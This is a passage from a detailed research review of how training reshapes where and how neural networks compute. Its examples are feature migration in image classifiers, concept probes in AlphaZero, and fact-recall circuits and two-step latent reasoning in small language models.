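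*Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) found that classes become easier to separate linearly at every hidden layer as a network's training accuracy rises. This general improvement probably doesn't fully explain sedimentation, because it should have lowered K for most features, and average K levelled off instead of falling. It could still explain a large part of sedimentation if important features benefit more than others.

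Fel and colleagues trained with only one schedule, which cut the learning rate (the size of each weight change) by a factor of ten at epochs 30, 60 and 80. They say further experiments are needed to test whether this schedule or the penalty on large weights affects the result.

### Following features through training

In an August 2026 study, Järve and colleagues addressed the first of these problems by tracking features across both layers and epochs. They used ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They trained it for 300 epochs on ImageNet, reaching 72.55% accuracy, and trained a second copy on Mixed 10, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. At each layer, they recorded only the CLS token, a list of 192 numbers in which the network collects information about the whole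 image.

To find features, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units. An encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers z, and a decoder tries to recover x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. In this study, z had 960 entries, but the autoencoder could use only about 32 of them per image. This limit encourages each entry to stand for something specific, such as a texture or a kind of animal. Järve and colleagues treated each entry as a candidate feature, though some had no obvious meaning to a human.

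The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint and layer, so feature 881 in one autoencoder has no connection to feature 881 in another. To compare features across autoencoders, they described each feature by its activation profile, meaning how strongly it responds to each image in a test set (50,000 images for ImageNet). They measured the similarity of two features with Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when both features rank the images in a similar order.

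To look for a feature at another checkpoint or layer, they compared profiles in two ways. First, they applied the original autoencoder to the new activations and checked whether the feature still responded to the same images. This can fail if the network still has the feature but represents it in a different direction. Second, they compared the original feature with every feature of the autoencoder trained at the new location and kept the highest correlation. This can fail if the new autoencoder didn't learn the feature. The similarity score is the larger of the two results.

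Repeating this at all locations produces a map of each feature, with layers on one axis and epochs on the other. The researchers ignored scores below half of the map's highest score, leaving out the feature's perfect match with itself. For each epoch, they then calculated the feature's centre, a weighted average of the layers where it was still detectable. Its drift is

centre in the last 5% of its active epochs − centre in the first 5%

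with some extra weight on epochs in which the feature is strong and concentrated in few layers. If a feature is equally detectable at layers 6, 7 and 8 at the start and at layers 4, 5 and 6 at the end, its centre moves from 7 to 5 and its drift is −2. A negative drift means movement towards earlier layers.

### The direction and timing of migration

Features moved towards earlier layers much more often than towards deeper ones. Järve and colleagues tracked features from many starting combinations of layer and epoch, and the share that moved more than one layer deeper never exceeded about 4%. Where migration was strongest, features moved an average of about 2.5 layers towards the input, roughly a fifth of the network's depth.

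Features that the researchers identified after the first epoch mostly moved from around layers 3–5 to layers 1–3 (layers are numbered 0 to 11). Those identified at epochs 100, 200 or 300 were usually most detectable beyond layer 4 early in training, and ended up one to three layers earlier. Class-specific features, such as one that responds mainly to a single breed of dog, did not move noticeably more or less than others, but they grew from 8% of the active features identified at epoch 1 to 33% of those identified at epoch 300.

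Features moved in both directions mostly early in training and moved less as they settled, which matters for deciding when to inspect a model. Deeper layers settled first and most firmly. Mixed 10 showed the same general pattern, except that the features moving to earlier layers came mostly from later layers, rather than from early ones as on ImageNet.

*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) found a similar division of labour between layers early in training in other image classifiers. The later layers formed a "tunnel" that compressed the output of the earlier layers and changed much less than they did during training. In VGG-19, an older image classifier, activity in the deeper layers collapsed to a few dimensions within the first 75 training steps. If later layers settle this quickly, most of any later reorganization has to happen nearer the input.

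*From Colors to Classes* (2025) found that, in several trained vision transformers, neurons in early layers responded mostly to colours and patterns, and those in the last layer to objects and places. The transformers showed this order even though their design does not prevent the first layer from computing complex features. That layer can combine information from the whole image, unlike the early layers of a ResNet, which combine information only from nearby pixels. Features may shift by a few layers while the overall order from simple to complex stays the same.

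### How far the two studies support each other

Järve and colleagues describe their results as consistent with sedimentation. They strengthen the case for it by looking for the same feature at different epochs, so the movement is hard to explain as one set of important features replacing another. However, they did not measure how much each feature contributed to the network's decisions. Fel and colleagues did measure this, but they did not follow individual features. So there is reasonable evidence that many features move to earlier layers and that important features are simpler late in training, but no direct evidence that features move because they are important.

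In the transformer, a drift towards earlier layers also doesn't necessarily mean that a feature has left the later ones. A feature that is detectable at layers 6–8 early in training and at layers 2–8 later on has a drift of about −2, the same as one that moves from layers 6–8 to layers 4–6. In the first case, the network has only made the feature available at an earlier layer, and the residual connections carry it forward. Järve and colleagues partly guard against this by not counting a feature as migratory if, on average, it is spread over the equivalent of more than about three and a half layers. The average drift of 2.5 layers was calculated without this restriction, so some of it may reflect features spreading towards the input instead of leaving the later layers.

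The matching method has a more basic limit, because two features can respond to the same images for different reasons. For example, a feature at layer 8 might detect sky from its colour, texture and position above the horizon. Later in training, a feature at layer 4 might respond to blue areas at the top of a picture. Nearly all the same photographs would activate both, so they would get a high similarity score. The feature would appear to have moved earlier, but the network might have learned a simpler substitute. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need images that should activate only one of the features, such as a blue ceiling or a grey sky.

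Järve and colleagues note several other limits. The autoencoders were still improving when training ended, and stronger claims would require repeating the experiment with different random starting points. Rank correlations can also be unreliable for sparse features, because these features are exactly zero on most images. The study covers one small architecture, trained on labelled images, and only features that a linear method can read. Features may develop differently in the many current vision models that learn from unlabelled images.

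Neither study tested whether the network uses a feature at the earlier layer where it becomes readable. Fel and colleagues' measure of importance applies to the feature's value at the penultimate layer, so it would be the same even if the network ignored the early version and computed the feature again later. Removing the feature at the early layer and checking whether its value at the penultimate layer changes would settle this for a given feature.

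### Evidence of movement in the other direction

Some information about classes becomes less prominent in the early layers during training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied ResNet-50s that they had trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. They measured how strongly each neuron favours a single class with the index

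(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and b is its average for all the others. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 has an index of 0.5.

The index rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Switching off the class-selective neurons in the early and middle layers also did more damage in the first epochs than later, most clearly in the group of layers just before the last. Penalizing class selectivity in the early and middle layers lowered accuracy if the researchers did it from the start, but had little effect if they began after the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network begins with crude shortcuts. Its early and late layers represent images in much the same way at that stage, so the later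 layers can pass on whatever class information the early ones have.

At face value, this is movement towards later layers, since decisions first rely on class-selective neurons throughout the network and later mainly on those near the output. The early layers in *The Confusion is Real*, which got better at separating classes and then worse, may be another example. But the conflict with sedimentation is smaller than it looks. Ranadive and colleagues measured single neurons, and a linear probe can still recover information spread across many neurons in a layer. Most of the decline they found also happened within about five epochs, whereas Fel and colleagues followed K over all 90. A network could quite possibly lose its crude early shortcuts and then slowly make its most useful features available in earlier layers. Still, these results are a good reason not to treat movement towards earlier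 layers as a general law, even for ResNet-50.

### Whether earlier features are harder to inspect

Neither migration study suggests that features became harder to inspect. They probably became easier to find with linear probes, because a feature with a low K is by definition readable across more of the network. Fel and colleagues also found that simple features in the trained ResNet-50 were less sensitive to image noise and stored more redundantly, so a probe could miss many neurons and still find them. *Shannon observables* (2025) describes related earlier work in which the number of neurons needed to read off an image's label fell during training, eventually towards one.

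Other information does become harder to find in the later layers. According to Malashin and colleagues, the end of a long training run removes the relations between classes from the last layers, because each class forms a tight cluster equally far from all the others. Halfway through training, a researcher could see from the activations that the network treats two dog breeds as more alike than a dog and a lorry. By the end, that information may be gone from the layer next to the output. This is closer to the compression claim than to the location claim, because the information disappears from a layer without necessarily appearing in an earlier one.

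Whether a probe can read a unit is also different from whether a person can understand what the unit responds to. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) measured the latter in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. They started from an experiment in which people see images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new images activates it more. To avoid paying people to judge millions of units, they replaced the participants with a program that compares how similar the images look. Its scores agreed well with human results.

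In a ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs, the average score rose steeply during the first epoch and then fell for the rest of training, even as accuracy improved. This is the most direct support in image classifiers for the inspectability claim, but the movement of features to earlier layers probably did not cause the decline. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple, easily understood detectors for things such as colours, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. They also scored individual units, not the features that Fel and colleagues or Järve and colleagues extracted. A unit can become harder to understand because it takes part in more features, even if each feature remains clear.

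Zimmermann and colleagues found the same trade-off across 835 vision models, where the more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. A later paper, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), casts doubt on whether this is a general rule. It collected more than 15,000 responses from human participants on six vision transformers and found no correlation between how well people understood a model's features and how well the model performed on any of the benchmarks tested. People understood features better when the features responded to a small region of an image, and when the model's representations matched human judgments of which things are broadly alike. Neither property depends in any obvious way on the layer where a feature first becomes readable.

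## Chess and Go networks that absorb the results of search

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is trained to shorten its computation, whereas any shortening in image classifiers is a side effect of training. AlphaZero chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, and its neural network learns to predict the result of the search in one forward pass.

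### The training loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a board position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p gives a probability for each possible move, v is the expected result of the game (from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win), and θ stands for the network's weights. Training starts from random weights and repeats five steps.

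1. The program plays a game against itself and runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that few earlier simulations have tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of the line, and the result counts towards the average value of the moves that led there.
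2. The share of simulations that chose each move in the current position becomes that move's search probability. The program picks its move according to these probabilities, which together form the list π.
3. At the end of the game, the program records the result z.
4. Training changes the weights to bring p closer to π, and v closer to z.
5. The updated network guides the search in later games.

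The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the game's result, the second penalizes differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search, and the third penalizes large weights.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. (The numbers are invented.) The search finds a strong continuation after B, and its 800 simulations split 200, 560 and 40. The target π is then 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The second term of the loss is

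−(0.25 × log 0.60 + 0.70 × log 0.30 + 0.05 × log 0.10) ≈ 1.09

It would fall to about 0.75 if the network matched the target exactly, so training raises the probability of B and lowers the other two. If the network had predicted v = 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and training would also raise v. The next search of a similar position starts by favouring B, so it can run more simulations of what happens after B.

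The training target includes only how often the search chose each move, not the lines of play that made a move look good. The network has to learn its own way of reaching the same answer in a single pass. This is close to what Anderson called knowledge compilation in people, except that AlphaZero still searches when it plays. It shows that a network can absorb the results of deliberation when the loss rewards it for doing so, but not that networks tend to do this on their own.

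### How much of the search the network absorbs

The strength of such a network without search is a rough measure of how much it has absorbed from search. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, started from random play. DeepMind (2017) reported that it went on to win 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but its network reached only 3,055 without any lookahead. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%, counting draws as half.

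*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament between several chess programs with and without search, and tests of the same programs on 10,000 puzzles. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that builds on AlphaZero's design, and Stockfish is a conventional engine that relies on very fast search.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
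|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, position evaluations only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, position evaluations only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
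| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The rows for move probabilities are the fairest test of a single pass, because a player that uses only evaluations has to compare the positions after each legal move, which amounts to a one-move search. On this measure, AlphaZero's network is 693 points weaker than the full program and would score about 2% against it on average. Leela's gap is 566 points. But Leela's network in a single pass is less than 200 points behind AlphaZero with search, so the gap between a network and its own search does not set a fixed limit on what one pass can do. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs differ in training and inputs, so comparisons between families are only approximate.

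They trained the transformer in the table on about 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days to produce. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the network can't be solving most of them by recalling stored answers, the mechanism that Logan's theory of automaticity proposes. It seems to have learned a general approximation of Stockfish's evaluations, but it is 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that produced them.

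Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping the number of weights fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. The network therefore needed several layers to approximate search well, but adding more beyond about sixteen did not help.

A single forward pass can still reflect fairly long plans. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a transformer from the Leela project that found a famous king walk by the grandmaster Nigel Short. In another position, the transformer moved to trap a white rook, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the white pawn that made the trap work.

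### What probes found in AlphaZero

We can't tell from playing strength what the network computes in place of a search. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside an AlphaZero network as it trained. They took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats, and wrote 116 of their own, such as whether a player has two bishops. The network had 20 layers, counting each residual block as one, and they trained it for a million steps.

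They fitted a linear probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint, using positions from human games. They scored the probes by R² for graded concepts and by accuracy above chance for yes-or-no ones. They then plotted the scores by layer and training step in what they call a what-when-where plot, which shows what concept is readable, when in training, and where in the network. The test positions stayed the same, so a change in the score must come from the network.

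Many concepts were barely readable until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training, after which probe accuracy rose quickly. By 64,000 steps, a probe at layer 10 could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an R² above 0.75. A second training run gave very similar plots. In the journal version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) add that accuracy typically levels off after about layer 10. They conclude that the later layers either select the move or compute something outside the study's list of concepts.

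They also tested which concepts best predicted the network's own evaluation, v. Early in training, the main predictor was material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000 steps. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, reached a similar view by watching games between checkpoints before he had seen the other results. He thought the program understood material crudely at 16,000 steps and solidly at 32,000, and that later improvements were largely in king safety.

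Some of the probe results look like absorbed search. The probes detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, and were more accurate in deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 positions where the prediction was far too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. They attribute this to AlphaZero's search, which can stop halfway through an exchange, so the network has to account for the next capture. Stockfish searches until the exchange is over, so its evaluation function doesn't have to account for that capture.

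However, McGrath and colleagues ran no causal tests of these concepts.

### Whether chess concepts moved to earlier layers

McGrath and colleagues report that some concepts became less readable in the later layers, but not that any concept became readable at an earlier layer as training went on. In well-trained networks, probe accuracy for threats, for the difference in material and for imbalance (a score for the mix of pieces on each side) peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. In the journal version, the drop for Stockfish's material score appears after 100,000 training steps. The timing for imbalance is less clear because the 2021 version places its decline after 100,000 steps in one passage and at all points in training in another.

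A drop like this can be mistaken for migration. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a probe scores 0.60 at layer 5 and 0.65 at layer 15, and later in training scores 0.60 at layer 5 and 0.30 at layer 15. The concept is now most detectable at layer 5 instead of layer 15, but it is no more readable at layer 5 than before, so this would not support the location claim.

The drop is more relevant to the claim that training makes computation harder to inspect. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the network discards the information after using it or only changes its form. In either case, someone who examined only the last layer of the finished network would miss concepts that are easy to find near the input.

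The network's design also limits how early some concepts can appear. Each operation combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to follow a bishop's move across the board, and training cannot move the detection of long-range threats into the first layer. McGrath and colleagues broke the activations down into recurring patterns and found that the pattern for diagonal moves covered moves of at most three squares at the first layer and longer moves at later ones.

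### Skill settings in one fixed network

Litman's *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (September 2026) found that skill was associated with movement in the opposite direction. The study examined Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players. One of the network's inputs is the Elo rating of the player to imitate, which Litman raised from 700 to 2500 without changing any of the weights.

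At each setting, Litman switched off the network's 128 attention heads one at a time and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. Litman then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighted by the size of these changes, to locate the centre of the computation. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper between the lowest and highest settings. For pawn, bishop and rook forks of the king and queen, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper. The centre also moved deeper for quiet moves and blunders, though by less than for knight forks.

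Unlike the AlphaZero probes, this test is causal, but it compares skill settings in one fully trained network rather than stages of training. A setting of 700 also differs from an early checkpoint because the trained network is predicting the moves of weak players, who often miss forks. It might detect a fork at the same layer at every setting, then use later layers to predict whether a player of that strength would see it.

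As with drift in the image transformer, the centre can move without any computation leaving the early layers. One head in layer 2 kept roughly the same effect at every setting, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as influential on knight forks. For example, if a head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 5 has an effect of 0.2, the centre is at 2.75. Raising the second effect to 0.6 moves the centre to 3.5, although the first head's effect has not changed.

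Litman reports that the psychologist Tom Griffiths had suggested the opposite result, because a more skilled network should compute features such as forks early enough for later layers to reuse them. Fel and colleagues proposed a similar reason for sedimentation in image classifiers. Litman's result does not refute this argument, because the argument concerns what a network learns. Repeating the experiment on checkpoints from Maia-3's training would test it. The AlphaZero plots don't much support the argument either. Litman reads the bishop-pair plot as showing that the concept is clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

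### Which part of the reasoning is visible

People interested in AI safety have used AlphaGo to explain why experts often cannot justify their judgements. The search is easy to display because it consists of sequences of board positions. The network's evaluation is more like a feeling about how promising a position is, and it depends on the combined effect of a huge number of games. On this argument, AlphaGo could show part of its reasoning but not the most important part. Someone could also modify the program to pick out lines of play that fit the network's evaluation. These might convince a listener, but the listener would still understand only superficially why the network rated the position highly.

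The network seems to be more important than the search method. AlphaZero at 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against its 16,000-step version, which used the same search method with a less trained network. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish while searching about 80,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, because its network picked out the positions worth searching.

Training may also reduce how much reasoning is visible in the search record. At first, the network spreads its probability evenly over White's 20 possible opening moves. After a million training steps, its probabilities are about as concentrated as an even spread over seven moves. The search runs few simulations on moves the network considers unlikely, so the record from a late checkpoint would contain less about why those moves are bad. This is an inference from how the search works, because McGrath and colleagues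 studied only the network and did not measure how informative the search was at different checkpoints.

The argument is less convincing about the network itself. Linear probes recovered threats, king safety and most of the variation in Stockfish's score, which suggests that the network's evaluations are not simply opaque. But only researchers with access to the activations can read this information, and the probes found it mostly in the first half of the network. When McGrath and colleagues looked for patterns without a list of concepts, most of the patterns they found in the later layers remained unexplained.

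Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went further into the later layers. They looked for directions in the activations that were consistently stronger along AlphaZero's preferred line of play than along worse lines from the same search. They kept as concepts the directions that helped a weaker checkpoint improve and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and tried new puzzles. Together they matched AlphaZero's solution on 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the lines and on 24 of 51 afterwards.

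This suggests that lines of play can teach experts something about how the network plays that they can apply to new positions. The evidence is weak because all four grandmasters studied the lines, so there was no comparison group, and they may have learned only to look for stranger moves. The concepts were harder to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe one as using tactical threats to improve the placement of pieces, but warn that such explanations may not fully capture the concept.

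## Language models learning facts and two-step inferences

AlphaZero's network learns by imitating the result of a search. A language model usually has no such target when it learns a fact, because its training rewards only correct predictions of the next word. If the computation that retrieves the fact becomes shorter or moves to other layers, that is a side effect. Researchers have followed small language models as they learned to recall new facts and to combine two facts in one forward pass. Recall improves by refinement under at least some conditions, but learning to combine facts adds a step to the computation.

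### How circuits for new facts form

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued training four pretrained language models on short biographies of 50,000 people. Most of the people were invented, and the rest were celebrities with invented details. One biography places Liora Shane Driscoll in Newport News, working at Google. The models could not have seen these facts before, so they had to learn them during the experiment. The models were GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, which range from 124 million to 1.3 billion weights.

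At each checkpoint, the researchers looked for the circuit that completes sentences such as "Liora Shane Driscoll lives in the city of". They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs (blocks that process each position in the text separately) and whose edges are the connections between them. To score an edge, they compared the sentence with one about a different person. They multiplied how much the sending node's output differs between the two sentences by how sensitive the model's preference for the right city is to the receiving node's input. The product estimates how much activation patching would change the preference, so the researchers didn't have to patch hundreds of thousands of edges one at a time.

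The edges with the highest scores, ignoring signs, make up the circuit. Ou and colleagues kept 8,000 of 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small and 50,000 of 886,597 in Phi-1.5, enough to reproduce more than 70% of each model's performance. They then measured how evenly importance is spread over the circuit by its entropy:

H = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

Here P(e) is the score of edge e divided by the total score of all edges in the circuit, and the sum runs over those edges. Suppose a circuit has four edges with scores of 5 each. Every edge has a share of 0.25, and H is 1.39. If the scores later become 17, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and H falls to 0.59. Importance is then about as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over 1.8 edges. (The numbers are invented.)

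In all four models, entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown began at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium, and epoch 1 in both TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. Each model's circuit also became more similar to its final circuit throughout training, and this change slowed at about the same points. Ou and colleagues therefore distinguish a formation phase, in which training establishes the model's main connections, from an optimization phase, in which those connections become more effective.

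They tested this in GPT-2 Small with the sets of edges from four checkpoints: the first, the last, and those just before and after the turning point. They ran each set with the weights from every other checkpoint and measured performance by how often the right answer was among the ten most likely predictions. No set improved during the formation phase, but all four did during the optimization phase. The two sets from after the turning point ended up 54% better on average than the two from before it. The choice of edges therefore mattered, but performance also rose while the edges stayed the same, as one would expect from refinement.

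There are two problems with counting the falling entropy as evidence for the compression claim. The number of edges in each circuit was fixed in advance, so the circuit became more concentrated without becoming smaller. More importantly, at the start the models could not yet recall the new facts, such as where Driscoll lives, so much of the fall in entropy may reflect a mechanism forming rather than an existing one becoming more compact.

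### Which layers learn first

Ou and colleagues describe the order of learning as "deep-to-shallow", with the deeper layers first learning to extract the fact and the lower layers then building richer representations of the person to extract it from. While the circuit was forming, the two GPT-2 models developed "mover heads", mostly in the middle and deeper layers. These attention heads carry information about the person to the end of the sentence, where the model produces the answer. The circuit also came to use a larger share of the connections leaving the middle and deeper layers and a smaller share of those leaving the lower ones.

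The claim about the lower layers is partly an inference, because Ou and colleagues did not directly measure whether those layers' representations became richer. They saw performance rise after the structure had settled and combined this with an earlier account of factual recall, in which lower layers collect a subject's attributes and later attention heads pick out the relevant one. Their claim is consistent with another of their findings, that circuits identified using rarely mentioned people worked about as well as the others on frequently mentioned people. This suggests that the models have trouble with rare facts because they represent them poorly, rather than because they lack a way to extract them.

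"Deep-to-shallow" describes the order in which layers learn, not a migration towards earlier layers like the one seen in image classifiers. During formation, the circuit itself shifted towards deeper layers. The finding closest to such a migration is that the answer became readable in earlier layers as training progressed. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to convert each layer's activations, here taken at the end of the sentence, into word probabilities. Early in training, the right answer was hard to find in the middle and deeper layers, but later it often appeared before the last layer.

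This makes the fact easier to inspect, but it isn't good evidence of migration, because the model was still learning the fact and an answer it hasn't learned won't be readable at any layer. A better test would follow facts that the model already recalls reliably and check whether more training makes their answers readable at earlier layers. All four models are also very small by current standards. Ou and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that findings about circuits in small models carry over to larger ones, but they did not test this for new facts.

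### Refinement or rebuilding

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi found much less orderly learning in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (January 2026). They trained three models on 9,171 updated Wikipedia articles and, after every epoch, asked them ten questions about each of 100 people and places. The models steadily became better at predicting the text, but their recall of facts rose and fell. They often learned about a person or place in one epoch and failed the questions about it a few epochs later.

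When the researchers trained the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, for 100 epochs on just the main articles, its score for factual recall peaked at about 37–38% between epochs 3 and 5, then fell to around 20–23% with further training.

Mousavi and colleagues used Ou and colleagues' method to trace circuits in this smallest model, with sentences about countries' current heads of state. After one epoch, most of the edges in the original circuit had dropped out, and the overlap continued to shrink. They conclude that training repeatedly rebuilds the circuits for recalling facts and overwrites earlier ones, rather than strengthening a stable set of connections.

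The two sets of overlap figures conflict less than they seem to, because Ou and colleagues compared each circuit with the final one, while Mousavi and colleagues compared each circuit with the first. If a circuit changes steadily from one set of edges to another, its overlap with the final set rises and its overlap with the initial set falls, so both results could come from the same training run. Comparing the circuits at consecutive checkpoints would show more directly whether a circuit settles down or keeps changing.

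The studies do disagree about whether recall stabilizes, and several differences between the experiments could explain why. The invented biographies mostly gave the models facts about people who were new to them, whereas a revised Wikipedia article may contradict something a model has already learned, such as who leads a country. Mousavi and colleagues also used LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training small additions to them. They applied it only to two parts of the attention mechanism, so the MLPs' weights could not change. Earlier research associates MLPs with stored facts, and the refinement Ou and colleagues describe depends on MLPs.

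There is also some evidence that training did not completely overwrite the original circuit. When Mousavi and colleagues ran the original circuit's edges with later weights, the edges performed best with weights from the last epochs. They could still support recall, even though they no longer had the highest scores.

When Ou and colleagues moved GPT-2 Small on to a new set of biographies, more than 60% of the circuit's edges changed, which resembles rebuilding. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced forgetting. Most plausibly, a circuit for recalling facts can settle while the training data stay the same but may change substantially when the data change. A map of such a circuit could therefore go out of date quickly during further training, without the facts becoming any harder to read.

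### Two-step questions in one pass

Recalling a single fact leaves little room for hidden reasoning, but combining two facts leaves more. Suppose a model has learned that Amir's mother is Leila and that Leila works for the post office. If it has to complete "The employer of Amir's mother is" without writing anything first, it can only combine the facts inside one forward pass. Leila is the intermediate entity, and a person solving the problem aloud would probably mention her.

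A correct answer does not show that the model inferred the intermediate entity. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might say "United States" only because the country and the actress often appear in the same texts. To prevent this, they excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

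Researchers can also avoid the problem by training a model from scratch on an invented world. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) did this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, which later studies of two-step inference have built on. Their main world had 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. They trained an eight-layer transformer on every fact individually and on two-step questions with their answers. The questions used only 38,000 of the facts, so the other 2,000 appeared only individually.

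The model answered more than 99% of its training questions correctly after about 14,000 training steps. Up to that point, it had answered at most 9.2% of new combinations correctly. Its accuracy on them kept improving with further training, and was nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps as the model had needed to fit the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

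To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues examined the model's internal activity at different checkpoints. In a question with the three symbols "Amir", "mother" and "employer", the model has read enough to identify Leila by the time it reaches "mother", so they replaced the layer 5 activity at that symbol with activity from a question about a different relation. This rarely changed the final answer early in training, but it did so much more often as the model generalized. The model had probably first memorized an answer for each whole question, then learned to identify Leila in the lower layers and look up her employer in the upper ones.

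Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment and saw the same change with the logit lens. After 3,000 training steps, the answer was readable before the intermediate entity had clearly formed. After 100,000, the intermediate entity was readable at layer 5, and the answer began to emerge at layer 6. They then blocked attention from the last symbol to the middle one in the trained model. Accuracy fell almost to zero when they blocked it in layers 6 to 8, but hardly changed when they blocked it in the lower layers. The upper layers therefore depend on what the model has computed at the middle symbol.

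### More compressed, but with more steps

Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each method has to store. With 7.2 training questions for each of the 38,000 facts, a model that memorizes everything must store 273,600 two-step answers as well as the 40,000 facts, or 313,600 items. A model that combines facts needs one copy of them in its lower layers and at most another copy in its upper layers, so it stores no more than 80,000 items. Training penalizes large weights, which favors the method that stores less. In line with this explanation, a stronger penalty made the model generalize sooner.

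The compression claim is therefore ambiguous between storage and computation. After long training, this model stores less but computes in more steps, because it now goes through an intermediate entity instead of going straight to the answer. In terms of Levin search, training found a shorter program that takes more steps to run. Logan's theory of human practice describes the reverse change, in which a person starts by calculating the answers and ends up remembering them.

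The new procedure did not let the model combine the 2,000 facts it had seen only in isolation, even after Wang and colleagues trained it for two million steps. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found that the difficulty lies in the second step. With enough training, a model can use an isolated fact to identify Amir's mother, but not to find her employer. The second lookup happens in the upper layers, and training does not push the model to store a fact there unless some training question uses that fact as a second step.

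Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, removed this limit in a smaller invented world by changing the training data. They added a second copy of every fact with a placeholder symbol in front, which put the relation in the position it has in the second half of a two-step question. The model then learned to combine the isolated facts too. It failed when they added such copies of only the isolated facts, so it apparently needed the familiar facts to connect the new format with the procedure it had already learned.

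Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts they had learned in further training, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. Models can therefore use a learned fact for some purposes but not others.

### Whether the intermediate entity can be read

Ye and colleagues' main contribution was to test whether being able to read the intermediate entity correlates with the model's ability to make the inference. They trained the same kind of eight-layer model, which learned in three stages. At each stage, they applied the logit lens to layer 5 at the middle symbol and checked whether it gave the right entity. "Practised" facts are those that also appeared in two-step training questions.

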